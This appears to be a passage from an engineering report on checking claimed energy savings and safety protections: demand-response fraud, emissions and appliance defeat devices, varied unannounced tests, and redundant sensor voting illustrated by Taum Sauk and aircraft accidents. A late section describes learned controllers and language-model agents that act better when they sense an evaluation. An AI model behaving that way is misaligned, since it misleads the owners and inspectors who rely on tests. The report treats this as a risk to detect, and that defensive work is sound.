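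A case involving Linde, which makes industrial gases at a plant in Indiana, concerned much larger sums. Under its demand-response programme, the Midwestern grid operator MISO paid for the difference between the plant's baseline and its actual load. FERC investigated whether Linde's participation between August 2017 and July 2022 had broken the programme's rules, and approved a settlement in January 2024. According to Utility Dive, Linde and the local utility, NIPSCO, agreed to pay $66.7 million in total. NIPSCO submitted Linde's offers to the market and was responsible for Linde's conduct there, but also collected 5% of the plant's demand-response revenue as a fee. An intermediary paid this way earns more when the claimed reduction is larger, so its approval is not an independent check.

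Some claims can be rejected before anyone calculates a baseline. FERC found in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) that a company called Ketchup Caddy had registered customers for demand response without their knowledge or consent. Anyone who pays for reductions from thousands of homes should therefore contact a random sample of the households to confirm that they agreed to take part.

Similar disputes arise over long-term efficiency savings. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million, plus interest, to two grid operators. The companies had sold savings from efficient products such as light bulbs, and FERC's staff argued that their programme had not caused those savings. The baseline here depends on whether shoppers would have bought the same products anyway.

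An average of the past few weeks may be a poor baseline for a data centre that offers to cut its load, because its electricity use can change abruptly when a large computing job ends or new servers arrive. If the data centre meets its target by moving work to another site on the same grid, its meter will show a real reduction, but the grid may gain nothing. The payer can avoid rewarding such a shift only by counting the load at both sites.

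For large groups of small devices, the payer can measure the baseline instead of estimating it. The European platform that manages 1.5 million heating and cooling devices could make no adjustments in a random 5% of its buildings during each event and compare their metered use with that of the other buildings. The grid operator should choose these buildings and keep the list from the platform until the event begins, so that nobody can prepare them in advance.

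## Testing when the controller cannot tell it is being tested

A well-designed trial with an independent meter shows how a controller performed during the trial. The controller may perform differently the rest of the year if it, or the company that supplies it, can tell when the trial is on. The best-documented examples, none of which involved AI, come from cars and household appliances, whose makers know the official tests in detail.

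### Volkswagen's cars on rollers and on the road

Regulators in the US and Europe traditionally measured a car's exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a fixed sequence of speeds, which in the main US urban test takes 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that these conditions are standardised and public so that an independent party can repeat the test fairly. The drawback is that manufacturers know exactly what the car will experience.

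Volkswagen's diesels met US emissions limits when tested on laboratory rollers. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, in a project for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could meet it on those roads and that the equipment wasn't reading too high.

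The researchers published their results in 2014, and US regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. On 18 September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused the company of evading the agency's tests. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in 11 million vehicles and has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

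The road tests had exposed the gap but not its cause, so Contag and colleagues examined the software. They found that the engine computer compared the distance driven over time with stored profiles of the official tests. While the drive matched a profile, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the computer weakened them, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. According to a legal complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, running the controls fully in normal use would have worn out the soot filters after only 50,000 miles, when the rules required them to last 120,000.

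The team collected 963 firmware images, copies of the software that runs an engine computer, and wrote a program to search them for such profiles. The program successfully analysed 924 and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44%. At least one profile was active in 333. The code came from Volkswagen's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017). The 44% therefore describes this collection, not all of the company's cars.

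Four of the software images, apparently released in December 2014, also checked the angle of the steering wheel. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen by then, so the software became better at recognising tests during the investigation. A test result from before a software update is therefore weak evidence about how the product behaves after it.

Contag and colleagues found a simpler defeat device in the Fiat 500X. Its emission controls ran fully only for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, roughly as long as many official tests. The software did not detect its surroundings, and a long enough test would have exposed it.

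Bosch made the engine computers for both companies. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch also created both defeat devices and that the carmakers then enabled them. However, the technical documents they relied on came from enthusiasts' sites rather than from Bosch. A company that sells a building controller may also not have written all of the controller's software, so the seller may honestly give assurances that are wrong.

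Searching the software took less than two minutes per image on average, but the program could find only devices that used stored driving profiles. The team had to identify Fiat's timer by hand. A road test does not require knowing in advance how a device works, because it measures the emissions whatever the software does.

### LG's refrigerators in Australia

LG registered several refrigerator models for Australia's energy label in 2007 and 2009, and marketed them as using 738 kilowatt-hours a year. Choice, an Australian consumer organisation, found that they used more, and reported that they had an energy-saving mode that came on in conditions like those of a test laboratory. LG denied any intention to mislead buyers.

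The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, was concerned that LG might have misled the public and that its compliance systems had failed to catch the problem. In a court-enforceable undertaking, LG promised to disable any energy-saving feature during tests, keep its compensation offers open until at least the end of November 2010, and test at least one model from each refrigerator family. It also agreed to test at least ten television models a year, although the complaint was about refrigerators.

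Disabling every energy-saving feature gives a conservative estimate of energy use, but it leaves out the savings that some features achieve in ordinary kitchens. Testers also can't disable a feature they don't know about.

### Changing one condition of the standard test

The EU-funded project ANTICSS (2018 to 2021) looked for similar behaviour across household appliances. *Circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling regulation and standards*, by Graulich, Rüdenauer and colleagues, describes its method and results. The project consulted 278 experts and collected 39 suspicious cases. The researchers set aside 21 as duplicates or as plainly compliant or non-compliant, and developed tests for the other 18.

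A product designed around the standard test will do well on it, so repeating the test reveals nothing. ANTICSS instead made a slight change to the condition under suspicion and kept the rest of the standard test the same. If the result then moved by more than the tolerance market inspectors normally allow, the researchers looked for an explanation.

For washing machines, the condition was the weight of the laundry. The standard requires tests only at full and half load, which for one machine meant 10 kg and 5 kg. The table shows its electricity use in the 60 °C programme. The third column, which this report adds, shows what the machine would have used if consumption followed a straight line through the measurements at the two official loads.

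| Load | Measured use | Straight-line estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 0.67 kWh | 0.45 kWh | +50% |
| 4 kg | 0.63 kWh | 0.50 kWh | +27% |
| 5 kg (official half load) | 0.55 kWh | 0.55 kWh | 0 |
| 6 kg | 0.95 kWh | 0.60 kWh | +58% |
| 6.5 kg | 0.92 kWh | 0.63 kWh | +46% |
| 8 kg | 0.88 kWh | 0.71 kWh | +25% |
| 10 kg (official full load) | 0.81 kWh | 0.81 kWh | 0 |

Increasing the load from 5 kg to 6 kg raised electricity use by 73%, to more than a full load used. Electricity use in real machines doesn't rise exactly linearly with load, but Graulich and colleagues found the jump inexplicable.

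The testers could not establish whether the washing machine was circumventing the test. It might have had a sensor that detected the exact test load of standard garments and cut consumption only then. Or it might have been efficient with any load near 5 or 10 kg, which would also benefit some households. Washing 5 kg of ordinary clothes would have been a useful next test, since it changes the garments but keeps the weight the same.

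One dishwasher came with instructions, written only for test laboratories, to remove or rearrange some of its racks. This made room for 16 place settings, compared with 12 in the machine as delivered. With the racks as delivered, the whole wash used slightly less energy, but the energy per place setting was 29% higher, at 60.9 watt-hours instead of 47.2. The laboratory figure was misleading because it divided the energy by 16 place settings rather than 12.

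A refrigerator's display switched off after 24 hours if nobody opened the door. The standard test involves no door openings, so the display stayed off throughout. Allowing for normal use of the display raised the annual energy consumption figure from 169 to 186 kilowatt-hours and moved the refrigerator down one efficiency class. The researchers classed the feature as borderline because the manufacturer had described it in the user instructions and it works the same way in homes.

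A television reduced its power from about 95 to 85 watts during the first 100 seconds of the official test video, which cuts rapidly between scenes. The laboratory said that, in its experience, such pictures never occur in real broadcasts, while the manufacturer said the feature also worked with content such as sport. But the declared power was 110 watts, well above the measured 85, so a buyer who trusted the label would have expected the television to use more power than it did. The manufacturer explained that it had left a safety margin for differences between individual sets. Graulich and colleagues did not classify the model as a case of circumvention.

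CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* says that six of the 24 models ANTICSS tested showed some kind of circumvention. The laboratories deliberately chose models likely to show it, so this isn't an estimate for the whole market. The project's estimates of lost energy savings are also uncertain. They are about 100 to 400 gigawatt-hours a year in the realistic scenarios, and 1,435 if every product capable of circumvention used it. Televisions account for 1,096 of the 1,435, although the television set tested had not used this capability to get a better label.

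Graulich and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse whether their modified tests give repeatable results, or results directly comparable with those of the standard tests. An unexpected difference is therefore a reason to investigate, and establishing the cause takes further tests.

### A varied test for a building controller

An owner can test a chiller plant in the same way. Suppose the supplier's acceptance test runs the plant for two hours at half its cooling capacity, and an independent meter shows an efficiency of 5.0. The owner should first repeat that test unchanged several times, because a later difference in efficiency is meaningful only if it exceeds the normal variation between runs. The owner then changes one condition at a time.

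| Change to the test | What to expect | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of capacity instead of 50% | A small change in efficiency | A sharp drop that no change in the equipment explains |
| Six hours instead of two | Steady efficiency once the plant has settled | A drop soon after the second hour |
| A weekday chosen by lot instead of the agreed date | No change, if load and weather are similar | A drop larger than the usual scatter |
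| The original test after a software update | No change, unless the supplier announced one | An unannounced change in either direction |

A sharp drop can have an innocent cause. At 60% of capacity, for example, the plant may need a second chiller, and two lightly loaded chillers can be less efficient than one. The owner can check which machines ran. If two conditions changed at once, it would be much harder to tell which caused the drop.

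A manufacturer that supplies an appliance for testing can pick its best unit or adjust it beforehand, so it is better for the tester to buy one from a shop or borrow one from a household. A building usually has only one chiller plant, but the supplier's engineers may tune it just before the acceptance test. Testing it again a few weeks after they leave will show how it runs with its everyday settings.

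The contract should give the owner the right to test without telling the supplier. The controller shouldn't receive notice either, so the owner should leave the test out of any building calendar or maintenance setting it reads. The owner should measure with a logger that isn't connected to the control system. The building's operators do need to know about the test, and one of them should be able to stop it if a room gets too hot or equipment behaves strangely.

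Measurements from ordinary use can then show whether the test was representative. Suppose that over the next three months the independent meter shows an average efficiency of 4.4, 12% below the test result, in hours with the same load and outdoor conditions. If the efficiency declined slowly, dirt in the heat exchangers is a likely cause. If it dropped the day after the acceptance test, the owner should ask the supplier what changed that day.

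EU law may eventually provide large-scale field data on appliances. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1781* (2024) allows product-specific rules that require products to record their own energy use. Manufacturers could then have to report this data to the European Commission, with the user's consent and without personal details. The data would cover far more homes than any laboratory could visit, but it would be self-reported, so someone would still have to check a sample of the products against independent meters.

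### Repeatable and unpredictable tests

Standard tests use artificial conditions so that two laboratories get nearly the same result for the same product. Otherwise, a manufacturer could dispute every failure. Testers use standard dust for vacuum cleaners, for example, and a standard video for televisions. The more precisely a standard fixes the conditions, though, the easier it is to design a product around them. An unpredictable test is harder to prepare for, but its results vary more.

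Suppose repeated standard tests of the chiller plant have a standard deviation, a measure of scatter, of 0.1. One standard test gives an efficiency of 5.0 and one varied test gives 4.6. If the varied test is equally repeatable, the standard deviation of the difference between them is:

√(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14

The drop of 0.4 is almost three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the varied test takes place on a random working day, with changing weather and occupancy, its standard deviation might be 0.3. The standard deviation of the difference is then:

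√(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32

The drop is now only 1.3 times as large, and chance could easily have caused it. Averaging nine such tests would reduce the standard deviation to 0.3 ÷ √9 = 0.1 and make the comparison as precise as before. In this example, making the tests unpredictable therefore requires running nine of them instead of one.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the range of possible test conditions and choose the exact ones at random. A contract could specify any load between 40% and 90% of capacity, with the owner drawing the value on the morning of the test. The supplier would know the range in advance but would have to make the plant perform well across all of it. The EU does something similar for cars. In 2017 it added an on-road test to its approval of new car types, and trip conditions such as temperature and speed can vary within set limits.

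Owners can use both kinds of test. The standard one is better for comparing products or spotting slow deterioration, and the unpredictable one is better for checking whether the standard result holds in ordinary use.

### Rules on circumvention and software updates

In 2019 the EU banned several kinds of appliance from detecting a test and automatically improving their performance in response. As Graulich and colleagues pointed out, this left other practices legal, including special instructions for laboratories. The 2024 regulation closes much of that gap. It bans:

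- products designed to alter their behaviour when tested, whether they detect the test or someone sets them up for it beforehand
- instructions specific to testing that change a product's behaviour to improve its result
- products designed to get worse within a short period after they enter service

A software update must not worsen performance on the original test beyond set margins unless the customer explicitly agrees beforehand. Even with consent, an update must not make the product fail the requirements that applied when it went on sale. Refusing an update must not cause any loss of performance.

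These bans on particular designs and instructions apply to a type of product only once the EU has adopted detailed rules for it under the 2024 regulation. The regulation excludes road vehicles where other EU laws already set the requirements. An owner therefore can't assume that the regulation covers a chiller plant's control software.

The UK's rules for electronic displays follow the narrower 2019 approach in a section headed *Circumvention and software updates*. They ban displays designed to detect a test and automatically improve their results. They also require the user's explicit consent before an update worsens energy use or any other declared figure, even slightly. Unlike the 2024 EU regulation, they don't mention instructions written for laboratories or changes that begin soon after purchase.

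Under both sets of rules, the standard test determines whether an update counts as making a product worse. An update that increased the washing machine's consumption at 6 kg, but not at 5 or 10 kg, would pass. Owners who care about a particular kind of use need to repeat their own varied test after each update.

### Euro 7 and the diesel cases

Euro 7, the EU's latest emission standard, took effect for newly developed types of car and van on 29 November 2026. It will apply to all newly registered cars and vans a year later, according to AusztriaHirek.hu's *Életbe lépnek az Euro 7-es környezetvédelmi szabályok* (2026). Great Britain will adopt it from 29 November 2027, Salisbury (2026) reports in *Government confirms Euro 7 for new vehicles*. Most of the attention has gone to its new limits for brakes and tyres and its rules on battery life.

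Euro 7 also requires cars to carry on-board systems that monitor their exhaust emissions, according to a European Parliament summary. Detailed rules from the European Union (2025) cover these monitors, warnings to drivers about excess emissions, and manipulation devices. Continuous monitoring removes the benefit of cutting emissions only during a half-hour test. But the monitor is part of the car, so its readings are self-reports, and inspectors will still need portable equipment to check them.

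The same problem affects batteries. Under Euro 7, an electric car's battery must keep at least 80% of its original capacity for five years or 100,000 km. If the car's own software estimates the remaining capacity, an overestimate could hide a worn battery. An inspector can check the estimate by fully charging and discharging the battery while an independent meter measures the energy.

Courts are still dealing with the older diesel cars. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. In England, about 1.6 million people have sued various carmakers, and the first major trial covered 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. Volkswagen was not a defendant in that trial, according to Just Auto.

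The judge rejected most of the allegations on 10 July 2026. According to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be intended to change how the emission controls work in response. The claimants could not prove their case just by showing that the controls worked less well outside the test. The EPA's much broader definition, quoted by Contag and colleagues, covers any device that makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with a few exceptions such as starting the engine.

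The High Court read the definition of a defeat device narrowly and ruled against a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars and a fuel injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. It found that a broader reading would have revealed more defeat devices, including some in cars from each of the lead manufacturers, although most of the allegations would still have failed. The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), say that the judge chose not to follow several decisions of the EU's highest court, and that the law in Britain now differs from the law in much of Europe.

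The ruling also shows how hard it is to prove a case from measurements. The court held that claimants must prove that a device made the emission controls less effective, and that calculations without test data would usually not be enough. But it found no fully satisfactory method for isolating the effect of one software setting. The ANTICSS tests have the same difficulty. Before signing a contract, buyers of a building controller can agree on the varied tests and how to interpret them, which can make a later dispute easier to settle.

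The litigation continues. On 8 October 2026 the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), but they can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Leigh Day intends to do so. The court also scheduled a trial for October 2026 to decide damages and other remedies. Mercedes has argued that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

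### Learned controllers that perform better under test

Engineers at Volkswagen and its suppliers had to decide what the software should do during a test, but a learned controller could come to behave differently under test without anyone deciding that it should.

A controller could perform better in tests than in ordinary operation simply because its supplier keeps whichever version tests best. Suppose version A uses 100 kW both in the acceptance test and in ordinary operation, while version B uses 90 kW in the test and 108 kW otherwise. A supplier that compares only the test results will install version B and report a 10% improvement, although the building will use 8% more electricity in ordinary operation than it would with version A. The more versions the supplier tries, the more likely one is to suit the test conditions unusually well by chance.

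A controller that keeps learning after installation could also learn on its own to tell inspections from normal operation. Suppose its score falls for overheated rooms only when engineers visit and enter the faults they find. During each visit, they switch on a maintenance setting that the controller can read. Over many visits, it could learn that overheated rooms lower its score only when this setting is on. It would then cool the rooms properly during inspections and save electricity the rest of the time. This would resemble Volkswagen's software, although nobody had intended it and the controller had no concept of an inspection.

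Language-model agents may not need such a signal in their training on the building. Some already behave better when a prompt suggests they are being evaluated, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's small experiment.

Test results can differ from ordinary operation even when the controller is working properly. If the acceptance test takes place on a Saturday, the controller may put empty rooms into standby and use much less electricity than on a Monday. Repeating the test on a working day would give a more useful figure.

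Reading the software worked well for Contag and colleagues because Volkswagen's engine computers stored driving profiles that a program could extract and compare with the official tests. This approach is much less promising for a neural network, where the equivalent behaviour may depend on thousands or millions of unlabelled numbers.

A practical alternative is to test a copy of the controller away from the building. The owner runs the copy on recorded readings from an ordinary day, once with the maintenance setting off and once with it on. If the controller has no legitimate use for that setting, its commands should be the same both times. The test is repeatable if the copy starts from the same state and any random choices are fixed. The supplier also doesn't know in advance which day or which input the owner will choose. The test shows only what the controller would order, so it can't replace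 a measurement of the plant. The copy also has to be the same version as the controller in the building, which may be hard to ensure if that controller retrains every day.

The supplier can reduce the risk by removing inputs that reveal a test and by scoring the controller on randomly chosen hours of ordinary operation. Neither measure helps if the supplier still chooses between versions based on one standard test.

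The law may not help much when a system behaves differently under test but nobody intended it to. The High Court's definition of a defeat device requires intention, and the EU regulation's main ban concerns products "designed to" alter their behaviour under test, so a supplier could argue that it did not design its product to do this. Both sides in the diesel trial also agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory. An owner can avoid both problems with a contract that sets required results for ordinary operation. It could require efficiency to stay within 5% of the acceptance result under comparable conditions, whatever the reason for a shortfall.

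## Adding sensors that do not fail together

Unannounced tests cover only a few hours a year, and a tank can overflow at any time. Where a wrong reading could injure someone, engineers fit several sensors and add voting logic, a rule that combines their signals into one decision. That decision is usually whether to shut the equipment down automatically, which is called a trip.

Boilers, large batteries and reservoirs need sensors that do not fail together, because they can do serious damage before anyone checks a second instrument. Most office readings don't need them, because a faulty thermostat won't hurt anyone before someone checks it against a thermometer by the window.

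### Voting rules

Suppose a pump fills a tank, and two sensors near the top should stop it when the water gets too high. Under a one-of-two rule, a signal from either sensor stops the pump. The tank overflows only if both sensors fail to signal, but a false signal from either one stops the pump needlessly. Under a two-of-two rule, the pump stops only when both sensors signal. One false signal then has no effect, but the tank can overflow if just one sensor fails to signal.

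With three sensors, the usual rule is to stop the pump when at least two of them signal. The pump still stops if one sensor is dead, and it keeps running if one gives a false signal. In general, a rule that requires k signals out of n tolerates n − k dead sensors and k − 1 false signals.

False trips can do harm even though they leave the equipment switched off. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, points out that they cause production losses, strain the equipment and add risky restarts. The Texas City explosion, for example, happened during a startup. False trips also make operators lose confidence in the protection, which may lead them to weaken it.

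### Faults that sensors share

The standard arithmetic appears in Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU. (PFD is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety system will not respond when something goes wrong.) Let λ be the rate at which a sensor fails without anyone noticing, and τ the time between tests. Suppose λ is 0.02 a year, or one hidden failure in 50 years, and someone tests the sensor once a year. A failure happens on average halfway between two tests and so stays hidden for half a year:

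one sensor = λτ ÷ 2 = 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.010

The sensor therefore has a 1% chance of being dead when the water rises. A two-of-three system fails when any two sensors are dead. The probability that a particular pair is dead, averaged over the year, is (λτ)² ÷ 3. There are three pairs, so the total is (λτ)², or 0.0004. That would make three sensors 25 times as reliable as one.

This assumes that the sensors fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one event makes several sensors wrong at once. The usual model adds a number β, the fraction of a sensor's failures that hit all the others too:

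two of three = ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ ÷ 2

With β at 0.1, this gives:

(0.9 × 0.02)² + 0.1 × 0.02 ÷ 2 = 0.0003 + 0.0010 = 0.0013

Three sensors are now less than eight times as reliable as one, and common causes account for about three quarters of the remaining risk. The table applies the same model to the other rules. Its last column assumes that each sensor gives a false signal once every ten years, that staff repair it within a day, and that a tenth of false signals affect all the sensors.

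| Rule | Chance of missing a high level, independent faults only | Same, with β = 0.1 | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 in 10 years |
| One of two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 1 in 5 years |
| Two of two | 0.020 | 0.019 | 1 in 100 years |
| Two of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 1 in 100 years |

Adding a second sensor and requiring both to agree (two of two) reduces false trips but also reduces safety, because the pair is almost twice as likely as a single sensor to miss a high level.

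In this model, adding sensors cannot bring the risk below 0.0010, because a common cause disables them all. Better sensors lower both terms, but common causes then make up a larger share of the risk. That share is 87% in the slides' example, where sensors fail less than half as often as here. Testing twice a year would cut the total from 0.0013 to 0.0006, if the test can reveal the shared fault.

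The result depends heavily on β, which is hard to know. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors. They describe criticisms of the checklist, including that some questions are ambiguous and the scores are unexplained.

Field data suggest a higher figure. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. Among 1,746 level, pressure, temperature and flow sensors, they counted 112 dangerous failures that the equipment had not detected by itself, 32 of which belonged to common-cause events. Hauge and colleagues suggest a β of 15% for such sensors, compared with 6% in a 2013 industry handbook. In the tank example, a β of 15% would raise the two-of-three figure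 to 0.0018. The 15% is a rough average, because rates varied widely between installations and many records had little information about the cause.

### The Taum Sauk reservoir

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir and letting it run back down through turbines. The reservoir had no spillway to carry off excess water, so preventing an overflow depended on stopping the pumps in time. On 14 December 2005, they did not stop in time. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), the report of an independent panel appointed by FERC, describes two layers of protection that had both stopped working. The wall around the reservoir had settled unevenly over four decades, so the heights below are relative to its lowest point.

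In late 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and replaced its level instruments. Three pressure sensors sat near the bottom, inside a plastic pipe that ran down the sloping side. Pressure rises with depth, and software converted the average of the three readings into a water level. To avoid piercing the new liner with bolts, the company fastened the pipe to two steel cables secured only at the top and bottom of the reservoir. When the fastenings failed, the pipe bowed sideways and drew the sensors upward, so all three had less water above them and read too low.

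The pumps probably moved the pipe, disturbing the instruments that should have stopped them. The readings were fairly steady while water flowed out, but became erratic when both pumps were running.

The company had plenty of warning. On 25 September 2005, winds from the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall. Two days later, employees climbed onto a vehicle and saw that the water was four inches from the top of the wall, although the controls showed the normal full level. One sensor was reading a foot higher than the other two, so an employee removed it from the average, then added 0.4 feet to the result. Since the water was higher than the display had shown, the removed sensor may have been the most accurate of the three. However, according to the e-mail about the change, the average rose after the removal, even though taking out a high reading should have lowered it.

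In early October, staff found the bowed pipe and lowered the automatic pump stop by two feet as a precaution. According to FERC staff's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), engineers finished designing a stronger mounting on 25 October, but the company postponed installing it until spring. Meanwhile, operators checked the water level by eye only once a week. Water Power Magazine reports that the staff of Missouri's utility regulator later called the breach "entirely avoidable" because the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable.

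The second layer was two probes near the top of the wall that completed an electrical circuit when wet. In November 2004 they were 1.0 and 0.8 feet below the wall's lowest point, and either could stop the pumps. A month later, after false trips that staff blamed on waves, someone changed the software so that both probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds. FERC's investigators found no document explaining the technical reasons. The delay itself made little difference, since one pump raised the water by less than an inch a minute. But requiring both probes instead of either one makes a missed high level about 17 times as likely in the tank example.

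Staff also raised the probes, and nobody could tell the panel when or why. After the breach, investigators found them 0.4 and 0.7 feet above the wall's lowest point. The upper probe was still below the top of the wall where it hung, but 33 other sections were lower than the probe. Both probes had passed their tests when new, and they worked when tested again after the breach.

A pressure gauge in the power station did give a better reading. It was connected to the penstock, the pipe that carries water between the reservoir and the turbines. At 5:50 a.m. on 13 December, the day before the breach, it indicated a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. An hour and a half later, after the water had fallen by ten feet, the gap was the same. The previous winter, the two readings had nearly matched. The gauge was less precise than the sensors and could show the level only when the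 water was still. FERC's report also shows that the gap drifted with the seasons. Even so, the lowered pump stop left only three feet below the top of the wall, less than the 4.2-foot gap, so the pumps could overfill the reservoir before they stopped automatically. The investigators made this comparison after the breach.

That night the displayed level hardly rose for 12 minutes with both pumps running, and the system recorded this without sounding an alarm. At 5:15 a.m. an operator at a distant control centre stopped the last pump. The display then showed the water 3.3 feet below the wall's lowest point, but the water was actually up to 0.7 feet above that point and already pouring over. The bank beneath the wall washed away, and more than five million cubic metres of water escaped in about 25 minutes, flooding a state park and destroying the superintendent's home.

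| Protection | What had gone wrong | Effect on 14 December |
|---|---|---|
| Three level sensors | One loose pipe moved them all | The display was about 4 feet too low |
| Averaging all three sensors | Staff had withdrawn one | Unclear, because it was in the same pipe |
| Pump stop lowered by 2 feet | The error had outgrown the correction | It would have acted about a foot above the wall's lowest point |
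| Either probe can stop the pumps | The software now required both | The lower probe probably got wet but could not stop the pump alone |
| Probes below the top of the wall | Staff had raised them | Water was overflowing before it reached either probe |
| High-water alarm | Only the upper probe could trigger it | No alarm sounded |
| Probe signal to the other pump | A mistyped name in the software had cut it off | None, because that pump had already stopped |

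Hendron and colleagues name the loose sensors and the high probes as primary causes, along with the missing spillway, the lack of systematic visual checks and a normal water level only a foot below the wall's lowest point. They criticise the company for choosing that margin when key decision-makers did not know the height of the lowest point to within a foot.

The change in voting logic may also have mattered. FERC's staff estimate that under the original rule, with a ten-second delay, the lower probe would have stopped the pump and kept at least the last 3.6 inches of water from going over the wall. Where the bank collapsed, the top of the wall was 0.4 to 0.5 feet above the wall's lowest point, almost level with the lower probe, so the pump might have stopped just as the water reached the top there. But water was already spilling over lower sections by then, and the bank might still have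 collapsed.

### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft measured its airspeed with several pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' finding that ice crystals probably blocked the probes, causing the measured speeds to disagree. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight control system rejected the data, as its designers intended. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft.

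The extra probes revealed that something was wrong, but they could not supply a correct speed because the same ice had affected them. A pump can stop when its sensors disagree, but an aircraft in flight has to keep going. Anyone designing a sensor vote for equipment that cannot safely stop needs another way to run the equipment and people who have practised using it.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. The aircraft carried two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Indonesia's investigators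 found that relying on one sensor had made MCAS vulnerable to that sensor's errors, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. They also faulted Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to repeated activations. After a second fatal crash, the US aviation regulator reviewed the design, and FAA (2020) lists reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues.

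Boeing's *737 Updates* says that MCAS now compares both sensors before it acts, and Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* says that it ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This resembles a two-of-two rule, which was the wrong choice for the pumps at Taum Sauk but makes more sense here because a false activation of MCAS can be deadly and the pilots can fly without it. Boeing also limited the damage from any remaining error by making MCAS activate only once and never push harder than a pilot can counteract with the control column.

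### Choosing sensors with different weaknesses

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common-cause failure into a root cause, such as ice, and a coupling factor, the thing that the sensors have in common and that exposes them all to it. An owner can rarely remove every root cause, but can choose sensors that have less in common. The cases that Hauge and colleagues found suggest where to look:

- Use different physical principles. Nine level sensors gave wrong readings because their measuring method did not suit the tanks. The buoyancy gauge at Texas City was misled by a change in the liquid's density, which would hardly affect a radar gauge that measures the distance down to the surface.
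- Mount them separately. Three pressure sensors close to each other failed because their connecting tubes had clogged. At Taum Sauk, a fourth or fifth sensor in the same pipe would have read low as well.
- Buy from different suppliers. Two identical sensors share any design fault. Two brands can contain the same component, though, so it is worth asking who made the parts inside.
- Give them separate power supplies and wiring, so that one blown fuse cannot silence them all.
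- Avoid shared software. Sensors from different makers can still fail together if the same program processes their signals. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the β calculation to software faults in digital control systems.

People can also make several sensors fail together. In the oil and gas records, someone had set the measuring range of three pressure sensors backwards, and two level sensors had wrong values in their data sheets. Hauge and colleagues attribute about 35% of common-cause failures in level sensors, and 40% in pressure sensors, to operation, maintenance and modifications. Using different brands does not stop a technician from making the same mistake on each sensor. The owner can have different people calibrate the sensors, or have one sensor checked every four months instead of all three on the same day. A mistake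 then affects only one sensor at first, and comparing its readings with those of the other two may reveal the mistake.

Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid mixing different kinds of sensor because the added complexity makes maintenance errors more likely. Their readings also differ slightly even when every sensor works, so the voting rule needs some tolerance. For a small plant, two well-understood types of sensor may be safer than three that nobody on site knows how to calibrate.

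The owner also has to decide how the vote works when one sensor is out for repair. A two-of-three system with a missing sensor becomes either one of two, with more false trips, or two of two, with more missed events. Staff who make this choice during a busy night may well pick the rule that keeps the plant running. Repairs can also take longer than planned. Hauge and colleagues found that faults the equipment had detected often stayed unrepaired past the maintenance system's limit, which was typically five days.

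### A shutdown that does not depend on the controller

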